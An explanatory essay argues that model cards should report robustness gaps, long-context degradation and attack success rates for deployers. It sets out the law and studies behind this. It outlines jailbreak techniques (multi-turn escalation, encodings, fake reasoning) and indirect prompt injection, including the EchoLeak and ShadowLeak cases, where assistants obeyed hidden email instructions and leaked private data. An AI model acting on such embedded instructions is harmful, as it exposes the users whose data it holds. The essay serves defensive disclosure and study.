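# Adversarial inputs and long-context failures in language models: what model cards should disclose

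## Model cards, context windows and adversarial inputs: the background

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Chat assistants, coding tools and programs that operate a web browser on someone's behalf all rely on this process. Developers who release a model usually publish a model card with it, a document that describes what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are.

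Two of those limits concern almost everyone who builds on a model. People can write inputs that make it fail, and its output often gets worse as the input grows, even within the context length the developer advertises. Developers can easily leave both limits out of a model card, because tests with short, well-meant inputs won't reveal them.

### Tokens, attention and the context window

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word but sometimes a fragment of a rare one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Each token has a number, and the model works only with the sequence of numbers, so developers state input sizes and prices in tokens. As a rule of thumb, a token of English text is about three-quarters of a word.

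To continue a text sensibly, the model has to combine information from places that may be far apart, such as a name in the question and a paragraph about that person two hundred pages earlier. It does this through attention. For each token, the model compares that token with those before it, weights each by how relevant it appears, and mixes in their content in proportion to the weights. It repeats this through many layers, each starting from the results of the layer below. The model learns how to assign the weights in training, and no rule fixes in advance which passage must count. Because the weights for each token add up to a fixed total, more weight on one passage leaves less for the others.

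The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology site, lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, and a separate output limit of 128,000 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or several long novels. The context window limits the length of the input but doesn't measure how well the model works at that length. The effective context length is the greatest input length at which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated task, so it can vary with the task and the standard even though the model's context window is fixed.

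Inputs also grow long without anyone intending it. A language model by itself keeps nothing between calls, so a chat application typically resends the earlier conversation with each new message. An agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a file editor, adds each tool's output to its input. A session that starts with a two-line request can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens within a few hours.

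### One sequence, several authors

The text in that input comes from different people. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. A deployer is a person or organisation that builds a product or service on a model someone else made, such as a bank that puts an assistant on its website. The deployer writes the system instructions (often called the "system prompt"), a standing text at the start of the input that describes the assistant's job and its limits. The end user, the person who uses the product, writes the request. Anyone may have written the documents and tool results that follow, such as an uploaded contract, a search result or the body of an email.

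All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show where the system instructions end and the user's turn begins, and developers train their models to give the system instructions priority and to treat a document as material to work on. But the markers are also tokens, and the model treats them as boundaries only because of its training. A programmer writing a database query can send the command and the data separately, so that the software never mistakes one for the other. A language model receives text from a web page and text from the user in the same sequence, and has to infer from markers, position and wording which to act on.

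An attacker writes or chooses text, images or file content, called adversarial input, to make the model behave wrongly. Sometimes the attacker is the end user, who wants help that the model was trained to refuse; an input that obtains such help is a jailbreak. In other cases, the attacker never uses the product but hides an instruction in a web page or email, which the model reads during a task and then follows. This is indirect prompt injection, and the end user is a victim. What an outside attacker can reach depends on the surface, which is the setting where the model receives outside content: chat, coding, web browsing or desktop control.

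Developers and deployers can both add safeguards, which are protections around the model such as a filter that checks what it reads or is about to do. One company may fill both roles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers tests on claude.ai, the company's own chat product, with safety instructions in the system prompt. It also covers tests without a system prompt through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model. A deployer who uses the API starts without those safety instructions and has to supply them.

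### The model card proposal

Model cards predate chat assistants. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019, so people commonly date the idea to that year. The nine researchers, at Google and the University of Toronto, were reacting to a series of failures in commercial systems, including face analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors had been discovered only after the products were in use, and what documentation existed had given buyers little warning. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets showing how each part performed under different test conditions, and the researchers wanted a similar record, one to two pages long, for trained models.

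"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed nine headings: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Several of these could already accommodate adversarial and long-context failures. Intended Use also covers uses for which the model is unfit, and one of the paper's examples warns against texts shorter than 100 tokens. The first description of the format therefore included a limit on input length, though this was a minimum. The Factors section lists what could foreseeably change the model's performance (groups of people, recording instruments, surroundings such as poor light) and which factors the developer tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. Evaluation Data should include challenging cases as well as typical ones. Metrics should indicate how the figures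 vary, for instance by stating whether a figure is an average of five runs.

The paper's central requirement was that the Quantitative Analyses section report results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors, because an average hides the cases in which a model does badly. In its example of a program that detects smiles in photographs, a much larger share of the "smiling" verdicts was wrong for older men than for other groups. Combinations matter because good results for women and for darker-skinned people can hide bad results for darker-skinned women. Similarly, a language model may handle long inputs and hostile inputs well, yet fail when an input is both.

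The proposal treated "adversarial testing" as a separate transparency tool, alongside outside audits and user feedback, and did not give it its own heading. Its authors conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's honesty. They also thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading presentation of results. Their list of readers includes software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, but not attackers, who can also read the card.

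### From two pages to three hundred

The format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes about 32,000 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But model cards still vary in structure. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading commercial models in *AI Transparency Atlas* and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. Google's current guide to the format uses four broad categories instead of nine headings, and lists adversarial testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) under evaluation, "where relevant".

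Meanwhile the large laboratories moved towards the system card, which describes a model together with the safeguards and settings that surround it in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share the same weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A deployer could not learn how either product behaves from a document about the weights alone. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In everyday use, "model card" refers to both kinds of document.

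System cards have recently grown long. বং-সময় সংবাদ's *ক্লড ওপাস 4 এবং ক্লড সনেট 4*, a Bengali post that should be treated with some caution because it reads like a machine translation, puts Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, runs to page 245, although the company had decided against general release of that model. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Later cards were somewhat shorter: the contents of the July card for Opus 5 end at page 193, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card for those models, puts it at over 200 pages. Cards this long are more typical of Anthropic than of the industry.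 In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi writes that OpenAI "does not drop the giant doorstops" and finds its card for that model stingy by comparison.

Part of the growth comes from new duties. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. The card covers the model's capabilities and safeguards, the decision to deploy it, and any change to the company's overall risk assessment, which is set out in a separate Risk Report on all its models. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised the June card twice within the month, and one correction removed the description of a grading change that had not been used in the runs behind the published scores. Anyone who relies on a figure from a card should therefore note the version's date as well as the model's name.

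Longer model cards do not make models easier to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark (a shared set of test tasks), they may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Robustness and the robustness gap

Robustness is the degree to which a model's performance holds up when conditions differ from those of the test the developer presents. A robustness failure can come from an input that is unusual by accident or from one designed to cause the failure, and the two call for different evidence. Neither is the same as failing because the task is hard. Suppose a deployer sells a tool that summarises contracts. If a contract's clauses contradict each other, so that experienced lawyers disagree about what it requires, a wrong summary is a failure of the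 model's general ability. If a scanner jumbles the columns of an ordinary contract, or the contract comes with four hundred pages of annexes, the legal question is no harder, but the input is unusual by accident. If the other party adds a line of white text on a white background, telling any software that reads the file to report that there are no penalty clauses, that party has designed the input to cause a failure.

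How useful an average failure rate is depends on whether the failures are accidental or deliberate. If jumbled scans turn up at random, a test on a representative sample gives a fair estimate of how often the tool will fail. An attacker, however, looks for an input that works and reuses it, so a failure that would occur once in ten thousand ordinary documents can occur in every document the attacker sends. The attacker may also have several tries, and the number a test allows before scoring a scenario is the attempt budget, k. A static benchmark, a set of test inputs that does not change in response to the model, captures little of this. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on how the model or its safeguards respond, captures more. Long inputs can be accidental or deliberate, since documents can grow through ordinary use and attackers can pad them.

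The robustness gap puts a number on the loss. Write S for the model's score on some task, and G for the gap:

G = S(headline condition) − S(harder condition)

The headline condition is the one behind the score that the card features. The harder condition may be an attack, a greater input length, or the presence of distractors, material that resembles what the task needs but is not it. For length, testers usually sort the test items into ranges and score each range, or length slice, separately. To take invented numbers, suppose a model answers 92% of questions correctly about documents of 8,000 tokens, and 71% about documents of 400,000 tokens:

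G = 92 − 71 = 21 percentage points

The share of wrong answers more than triples, from 8% to 29%. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that does badly in both conditions also has a small gap.

The subtraction is meaningful only if a single condition changes between the two scores. If the longer documents also come with harder questions, G reflects both the loss of robustness and the harder questions. The same score must also be measurable in both conditions. For example, the share of tasks that the model completes correctly can be measured with and without an attack. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, counted over a stated unit such as attempts or scenarios. It cannot go into the formula directly because it has no counterpart in a test without attacks.

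Test conditions also include safeguards. Anthropic states that, unless the card specifies otherwise, it tested the final snapshot of Claude Opus 5 (a saved version of the model from training) with safeguards included. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described tests of the model as an agent in coding and computer use without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. Both choices are defensible, since tests without safeguards show what the model itself does, and tests with them are closer to what a customer encounters. A deployer comparing two figures has to check whether each test included safeguards.

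## What people who build on a model need its card to tell them

A deployer has to choose a model, decide how much text to send it, connect it to tools and private data, add safeguards, and retest the product when something changes. Each decision depends on how the model fails as well as how it performs in good conditions. A robustness figure is useful if a different value would change one of these decisions.

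### Choosing a model and deciding how much to send it

Deployers tend to compare models by their headline scores, and the robustness gap can reverse the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A answers 90% of questions about short contracts correctly and 60% of questions about long ones, while model B manages 86% and 80%. If a share p of the questions concerns long contracts, the overall scores are:

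A: 90 − 30p

B: 86 − 6p

The two are equal when p, the share of long contracts, is one-sixth. B is the better choice for a deployer with a larger share, although A leads on short contracts. Without scores by length, the deployer can't make this calculation and will probably choose A, then learn about the difference from customers.

Deployers can't do the same sum for attacks, because attackers decide how often they happen. They need a success rate for the kind of attack they face, through the channel an attacker would use, with a statement of how many attempts the attacker was allowed. A company that runs a public chatbot worries mainly about jailbreaks, whereas one whose software reads incoming invoices worries about indirect prompt injection. A low jailbreak rate in chat is of little use to the second company, which may mistake it for a measure of the model's overall security if the card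 gives no other figure.

A deployer can give the model a whole case file or add a search step that picks out the relevant pages first. To choose between these designs, the deployer needs scores at several lengths on a task that resembles its own. Without them, it is easiest to send everything, but the deployer then pays for more tokens and may get worse answers. These errors are hard to notice because a wrong answer about a long file triggers no error message and looks much like a right one. A deployer who cuts every contract into short pieces to avoid this will sometimes separate a clause from the definition that changes its meaning. Deployers of chat products face a similar choice. A model's safety behaviour can weaken as a conversation grows, so they have to decide when to shorten the history or start a new conversation.

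### Connecting tools and private data

Outsiders can inject instructions into an assistant only if it reads text from someone other than its user. The danger grows when the assistant can also look up private data and send information out, because an injected instruction can make it fetch the data and pass it on. Before connecting an assistant to a mailbox, a deployer needs to know how often indirect prompt injection succeeds in a setting with similar tools. If the rate is high, the deployer might leave the mailbox unconnected, or let the assistant read mail but require a person's approval before it sends anything. A low rate may justify more freedom, depending also on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm one success would do.

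Two security flaws from 2025 show what can happen when a company connects all these parts. The security firm Aim Security discovered one, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's email and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack began with an email from an outsider. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instruction in it, collected data from elsewhere and encoded that data in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

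The flaw has an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both put the loss of confidentiality at the highest level. Microsoft's rating is higher because it includes two risks that the other rating excludes: damage spreading beyond the faulty component and an attacker altering data.

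The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of the flaw as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. That entry can't rule out later attacks, but Microsoft also reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft hosts the service and fixed the flaw there, so customers had no patch to install. The entry in GCVE's database covers the product as a whole and doesn't include the name of the model inside Copilot or the share of attempts that worked. A deployer building a similar assistant can learn from the entry that such an attack is possible, but needs a model card to learn how often such attacks succeed.

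The other flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send an email with visually hidden instructions that told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after learning of it. As with EchoLeak, the public evidence is a working demonstration, with no known victims. These demonstrations show that the attacks worked against commercial products, but not how much damage such attacks have done.

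Microsoft has since published a record of another leak in the same assistant, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The record, dated 7 May, has the same title as the EchoLeak entry but a new number, CVE-2026-26129. The title would fit any flaw that exposes information, so it doesn't prove that this leak also involved an injected instruction. Deployers can conclude only that the 2025 repair closed one route to the data and that others remained.

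### Adding safeguards and retesting

In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the stolen data left from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might therefore have seen no trace of it. A safeguard against that attack has to run where the agent runs, or limit what the agent can reach.

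A deployer needs the attack success rate with and without each safeguard to decide which ones to buy or build. If a card gives only the rate with safeguards, a deployer who calls the model through the API may rely on a filter that the API doesn't include. A deployer who sees only the rate without them may reject a model that would be safe enough with an ordinary filter. The card should also state how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work. For example, if a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents, a deployer who processes 20,000 harmless documents a day will have 200 wrongly blocked documents to deal with daily and will be strongly tempted to switch the filter off.

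Deployers have to decide whether to retest with each new model version, because scores can fall between versions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored lower than its predecessor on long-context tests. A card helps most if it gives results for the old and new versions on the same test with the same settings. Deployers can then test first in the areas where scores dropped sharply. Without the comparison, they must either repeat every test at each release or trust the new version without testing it.

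Deployers can also change their product so that a card's figures no longer apply to it, because those figures describe the model only under the tested conditions. A team that tested an assistant on ten-page letters may later let customers upload entire archives, or add a web browser to a tool that used to read only internal files. If the model runs on a hosted service, the operator can change safeguards without any action by the customer. EchoLeak's repair was a welcome change of this kind, but another change could loosen a filter that a deployer depends on. Each result measured with safeguards therefore needs a date and a description of the safeguards in force.

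### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union, California and New York all have disclosure rules for developers of general-purpose or frontier models. None requires developers to publish or give deployers a robustness figure or scores at different input lengths. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to explain a model's limitations to the companies that build on it.

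The EU AI Act calls such a company a "downstream provider". Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, a developer must give downstream providers documentation that enables them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The wording leaves open whether a developer can simply warn that the model performs worse on very long inputs or must also state how much worse. Where the size of the drop decides whether a product is viable, the stronger reading is that the developer must state it, because a deployer can't have a good understanding of the limitation without knowing how large it is.

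The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that deployers are entitled to. This includes the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture and number of parameters, as well as the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, with "context window length" as the example of maximum size. Developers already advertise that number, and the list has no item for how well the model works near it. The list covers information about the data used in testing but omits test results.

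Under a separate duty in Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. A regulator may therefore see a figure that a deployer has never seen, and confidentiality rules apply to what the regulator obtains. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and certain other information public, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A small firm that builds on an exempt model may have no legal claim to documentation, although it can test the weights itself. The Commission can amend Annex XII as the technology develops, so it could require robustness figures without a new Act.

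Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which means a risk from highly capable models that could have a significant impact on the Union market and spread through the products built on them. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. A weakness that thousands of products inherit from one model might qualify, but a leak from one company's mailbox would hardly do so. The article sets no attack success rate, attempt budget or pass mark, and it does not require developers to send the test results to deployers.

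Developers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Its standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The items for downstream providers include maximum input size. The form has no field for evaluation results or robustness, although it does have one for the energy used in training, which must be given in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures.

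The code's most useful provision for a deployer is the right to request information beyond what is in the form. Under Measure 1.2 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories commit to giving downstream providers, on request, the additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days, subject to protection for trade secrets. A deployer could ask how accurate the model is at 400,000 tokens, or how often instructions injected into email succeed. It is unclear whether a developer without such a result must run the test, and the measure binds only signatories. They also commit to keeping earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market, which preserves a record of what they told deployers and when.

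The American laws focus on catastrophic risk. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, covering its release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. The report does not have to state the context window. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The theft of one person's mailbox falls far below that threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as a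 "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

California's law lets a developer put the required information in a model card or system card, and a card can comply without covering prompt injection or long inputs. The law also permits redactions that protect cybersecurity or trade secrets, if the developer describes and justifies them as far as those concerns allow. Redacting working attack texts is sensible, but there is less reason to redact an attack's success rate, because a percentage gives an attacker little to copy.

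New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same contents in the transparency report. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to the New York State Senate's 2026 text, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that companies that only build on other developers' models fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. A business that buys a finished assistant from such a company can't use this law to demand robustness results from the seller.

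Neither state's incident reports would fill the gap. Both laws define a critical safety incident by events such as bodily injury after the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. A case like EchoLeak, with exposed data and no known victims, would not meet the definition. Deployers who want figures for ordinary commercial harm have to get them from voluntary disclosure, contracts or their own tests.

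### Whether deployers read and use cards

The case for putting these figures in a card assumes that documentation affects what people do. *What's documented in AI?*, the best-known test of that assumption, uses data from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About 43% of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. These percentages can't show that cards attract users, because developers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular.

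The researchers found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. An earlier study of Hugging Face's users had identified limitations as one of the two hardest sections to write. One technical limit that developers did describe was a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, an average that can hide a robustness gap.

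The researchers then ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards, averaging just under 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

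effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero.

The researchers' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch is weak. They uploaded the cards in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, so the holiday on 24 November fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. One positive result and one null result from 42 models are a reason to look further, but they can't support a general claim that cards increase use.

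Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a warning works. A more detailed page may be easier to find in a search, and people can download a model without reading about its limits. A good robustness section might reduce downloads, because people with long documents or hostile users would learn that the model won't suit them. A better experiment would offer deployers the same models with and without the robustness figures, and record which model they chose, what safeguards they added and how their products failed.

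Later studies cover how cards are written more than how they are used. In their 2025 review of 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in over 90% and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Their 11 categories included limitations and safety evaluation, but robustness and input length had no separate category. The rise from the 2022 figure for evaluation may be partly real, but the two teams used different samples and methods. Neither team observed a deployer reading a card and making a decision.

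Sceptics can reasonably object that developers would be adding figures to documents few people open, especially when system cards run to 200 or 300 pages. A small company may choose a model by price, reputation and a week's trial. Companies without security staff most need a warning about prompt injection, but they are probably the least likely to find it on page 140. A trial on the company's own data also has an advantage over any card, because it measures the product the company will sell.

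But a week-long trial with friendly users will reveal little about how the model handles attacks, and few small companies can afford to build adaptive attacks or label the answers to hundreds of questions about very long documents. The developer can run those tests once for all its customers. Not every customer has to read the results, because one engineer, auditor or outside reviewer who finds a bad figure can warn many others. A developer who has to publish the figure must also measure it first, which gives its staff a chance to fix the weakness before release.

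This reply supports adding a short set of figures that deployers can find and match to their own product much more strongly than it supports adding another fifty pages of description. Writing such a summary need not take long, since the cards in the Hugging Face experiment took about 40 minutes each. Most of the work is in the testing, and a developer who has already done it saves little by leaving the results out of the card.

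## The kinds of adversarial input and why they work

A card's author can't test a model against every attack that researchers have described. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues collected 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and found one of them under 29 different names (*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, 2026). A card's author can better judge which kinds matter for a product by asking which part of the input an attacker can write and what fails if the attack works.

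### Who writes the input and what fails

The US standards agency NIST (2025) groups attackers by their access. Someone with "query access" can send messages to the model, as any customer of a public chatbot can. Someone with "resource control" can change a document, web page or other source that the model will read. NIST also lists attackers who control the training data or the model itself, but they change the model rather than its input.

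NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups: making the system slow or unavailable, making it work against its purpose, extracting private information, and getting past the owner's restrictions on its output. Iyer and colleagues use similar groups and separate attacks that require only a harmful answer from attacks that require the model to take an action. A chatbot without tools can't send an email or delete a file, so its developer can concentrate on harmful answers.

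| Class | Who writes it, and where | Usual failure | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling, format or wording | Any user, often by accident | Wrong answer | Always |
| Irrelevant sentences in a short problem | A user or the author of a document, often by accident | Wrong answer | The product calculates or reasons from other people's text |
| Jailbreak | The end user, in one or more messages | Help that the model should refuse | The public can use the product |
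| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, in material the model reads | Unwanted action or leaked data | The model reads outside content |
| Misleading image | A user or an outsider, in a picture or on a screen | Wrong description, forbidden help or unwanted action | The model accepts images or operates a screen |
| Computation-wasting input | A user or an outsider | Delay and cost, often with a correct answer | The model reasons at length before it answers |

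The classes overlap. For example, a puzzle hidden in a web page to waste computation is also an indirect prompt injection. Developers who list such an attack under only one class should state which in the model card.

### Small changes and irrelevant sentences

Anyone who can type to a model can change the spelling, layout or wording of a request without changing its meaning. A customer might ask a shop's assistant about a parcel he "recieved", or paste the question as a table. The tokenizer splits the misspelled word into different pieces, so the model receives a different sequence of numbers. In training, a model learns which sequences tend to go with which continuations. These surface patterns usually follow the meaning, but a small change can break one and make the model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. An attacker can search for such a change, for instance to make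 a model misjudge a product review.

Wording alone can have a large effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took attack texts that imitated the target models' style of reasoning and had another language model rephrase each one to remove the style but keep the argument. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Those texts were written to mislead and the rephrasing was thorough, so a deployer can't use the result to estimate how often an ordinary typing error spoils an answer.

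Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose a problem asks how much Mia pays for four notebooks at £2 each, and mentions that her brother already has three notebooks. The answer is still £8. An attacker who can write part of a problem, such as the description in an insurance claim, could add a detail like this to get a wrong result, though honest claimants add such details too.

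Good test items of this kind take some care to write. For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three extra clauses for each problem template, and the researchers picked one by hand. The clause had to leave the calculation unchanged, since otherwise the item would be a different problem with a different answer. It also had to be plausible enough to distract, because a model could discard a clause that looked out of place.

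*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports tests of six models on maths problems containing one to 15 irrelevant items. All six did worse with more irrelevant items. Step accuracy, which measures the reasoning more directly than the final answer does, fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta on problems with a reasoning depth of five.

Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but distractors still lower their scores. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used problems in Bengali, the drop was 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, and these models wrote about five times as many tokens as standard models. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, is small, so the drop may be different for the large commercial models that most deployers consider.

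A common explanation is that textbook problems rarely include a number the solution doesn't need. A model can therefore do well in training by finding a use for every number, then go wrong when a problem includes an extra one. This is still a hypothesis, though *DAGGER* offers some support for it. The most damaging distractors were quantities that belonged to a related person or thing, with error rates of 46% to 94%. But a model that simply loses track of which quantity belongs to which person or thing would make the same mistakes.

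Irrelevant items also did more harm in problems that needed more steps, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because anything that makes errors more likely at each step would produce the same pattern. If a model picks the right quantities with probability q at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is q^n. Suppose distractors lower q from 0.95 to 0.90. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 81% on two-step problems and from 77% to 59% on five-step problems.

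### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak needs only the access that every user has. Suppose, for example, that a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user might try to get the ending in one turn by presenting the request as a proofreading job. Over several turns, the user could ask about each suspect separately, without ever asking directly who did it. The user could also ask in Welsh or in Morse code.

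Refusal training probably covers fewer kinds of input than a model can handle. According to NIST's outline, developers first train a language model on a large quantity of raw internet text, then on much smaller sets of human-written examples and comparisons. The model may have learned Morse code from the internet text. If the examples of refusal are mostly plain requests in English, the model may answer a request in Morse code that it would refuse in English. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and a clever request can make that training conflict with refusal training.

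Counts of known attacks fit this explanation but can't prove it. Iyer and colleagues identified 132 types of attack that disguise the input, for example through an encoding, and 125 of them aim to get past a model's safety training. Of 122 types that rely on persuasion or deception, 108 have the same aim. These counts cover published ideas and don't measure how often any of them works. The researchers also defined each technique by the defence it bypasses, so some of the pattern comes from the definitions.

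Training results are better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to generate training material for its models. An early version found attacks built on fake reasoning, which succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If training on more kinds of attack closes a gap, missing coverage was probably part of the cause. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the added attacks.

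Ye and colleagues studied a similar attack in a single turn, using 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these were undisguised. Standard jailbreaks did no better, according to figures the researchers took from OpenAI's model cards, so a deployer who had read only the cards would have expected the models to resist almost completely. When the researchers added invented reasoning in the style of the model's own, the three GPT-5 models failed on 17% to 52% of requests, and the other three failed on more than 80%.

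Spreading a request over several turns works differently, because each message can look acceptable and the model's own earlier answers become part of the input. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to all 300 election-related requests that broke the company's rules when each was sent as a single message. In 120 conversations in which a simulated user escalated gradually, it responded appropriately 91% of the time (± 4 points). The conversations used different scenarios and a different standard of success, so the nine-point difference doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, but it does show that a perfect score on single messages can't replace a test with conversations.

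A score in English also doesn't show how a model will behave in other languages. Anthropic warns in the same card that Opus 5's output quality varies by language, but how well a model writes Welsh doesn't establish whether it will refuse what it should in Welsh. A developer who sells a product in ten languages needs refusal rates for each of them.

### Instructions hidden in outside content

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model should treat the CV as data but may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

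NIST traces this and many other security flaws in language model applications to the use of a single channel for both instructions and data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a simple example. The researchers asked a model to add 74 and 98 and to ignore a marked section of the input. An attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42 instead of 172. The marks and the instruction to ignore the section were also text, so they reached the model through the same channel as the attack.

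These models take all their input through a single channel, but that doesn't explain why a model obeys a document when its developer has trained it to obey only the user. Ye and colleagues explain this as role confusion. In their account, a model identifies the speaker mainly from how the text sounds and relies less on the markers that label it.

To test this, they took ordinary web text and put identical passages inside the markers for five roles: system instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which role's markers surrounded each token. The passages were the same in all five cases, so the classifier couldn't rely on wording and had to pick up the trace that the markers left inside the model. For a token t with internal state h_t, one of its outputs was:

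CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. CoTness is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the model represents a token as its own reasoning.

The researchers applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning passages had an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the average was still 85% and the passages' probability of being user text was only 2%, so their style had outweighed the explicit label.

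Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest measured confusion to 70% in the group with the highest. This is a correlation, but the rephrasing experiment supports a causal reading, since removing the style made most of the attacks fail. Weaker arguments in the rephrased texts don't seem to explain those failures, because absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Such a classifier needs the model's internal states, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. For the GPT-5 models, the explanation therefore rests on how they behaved under attack.

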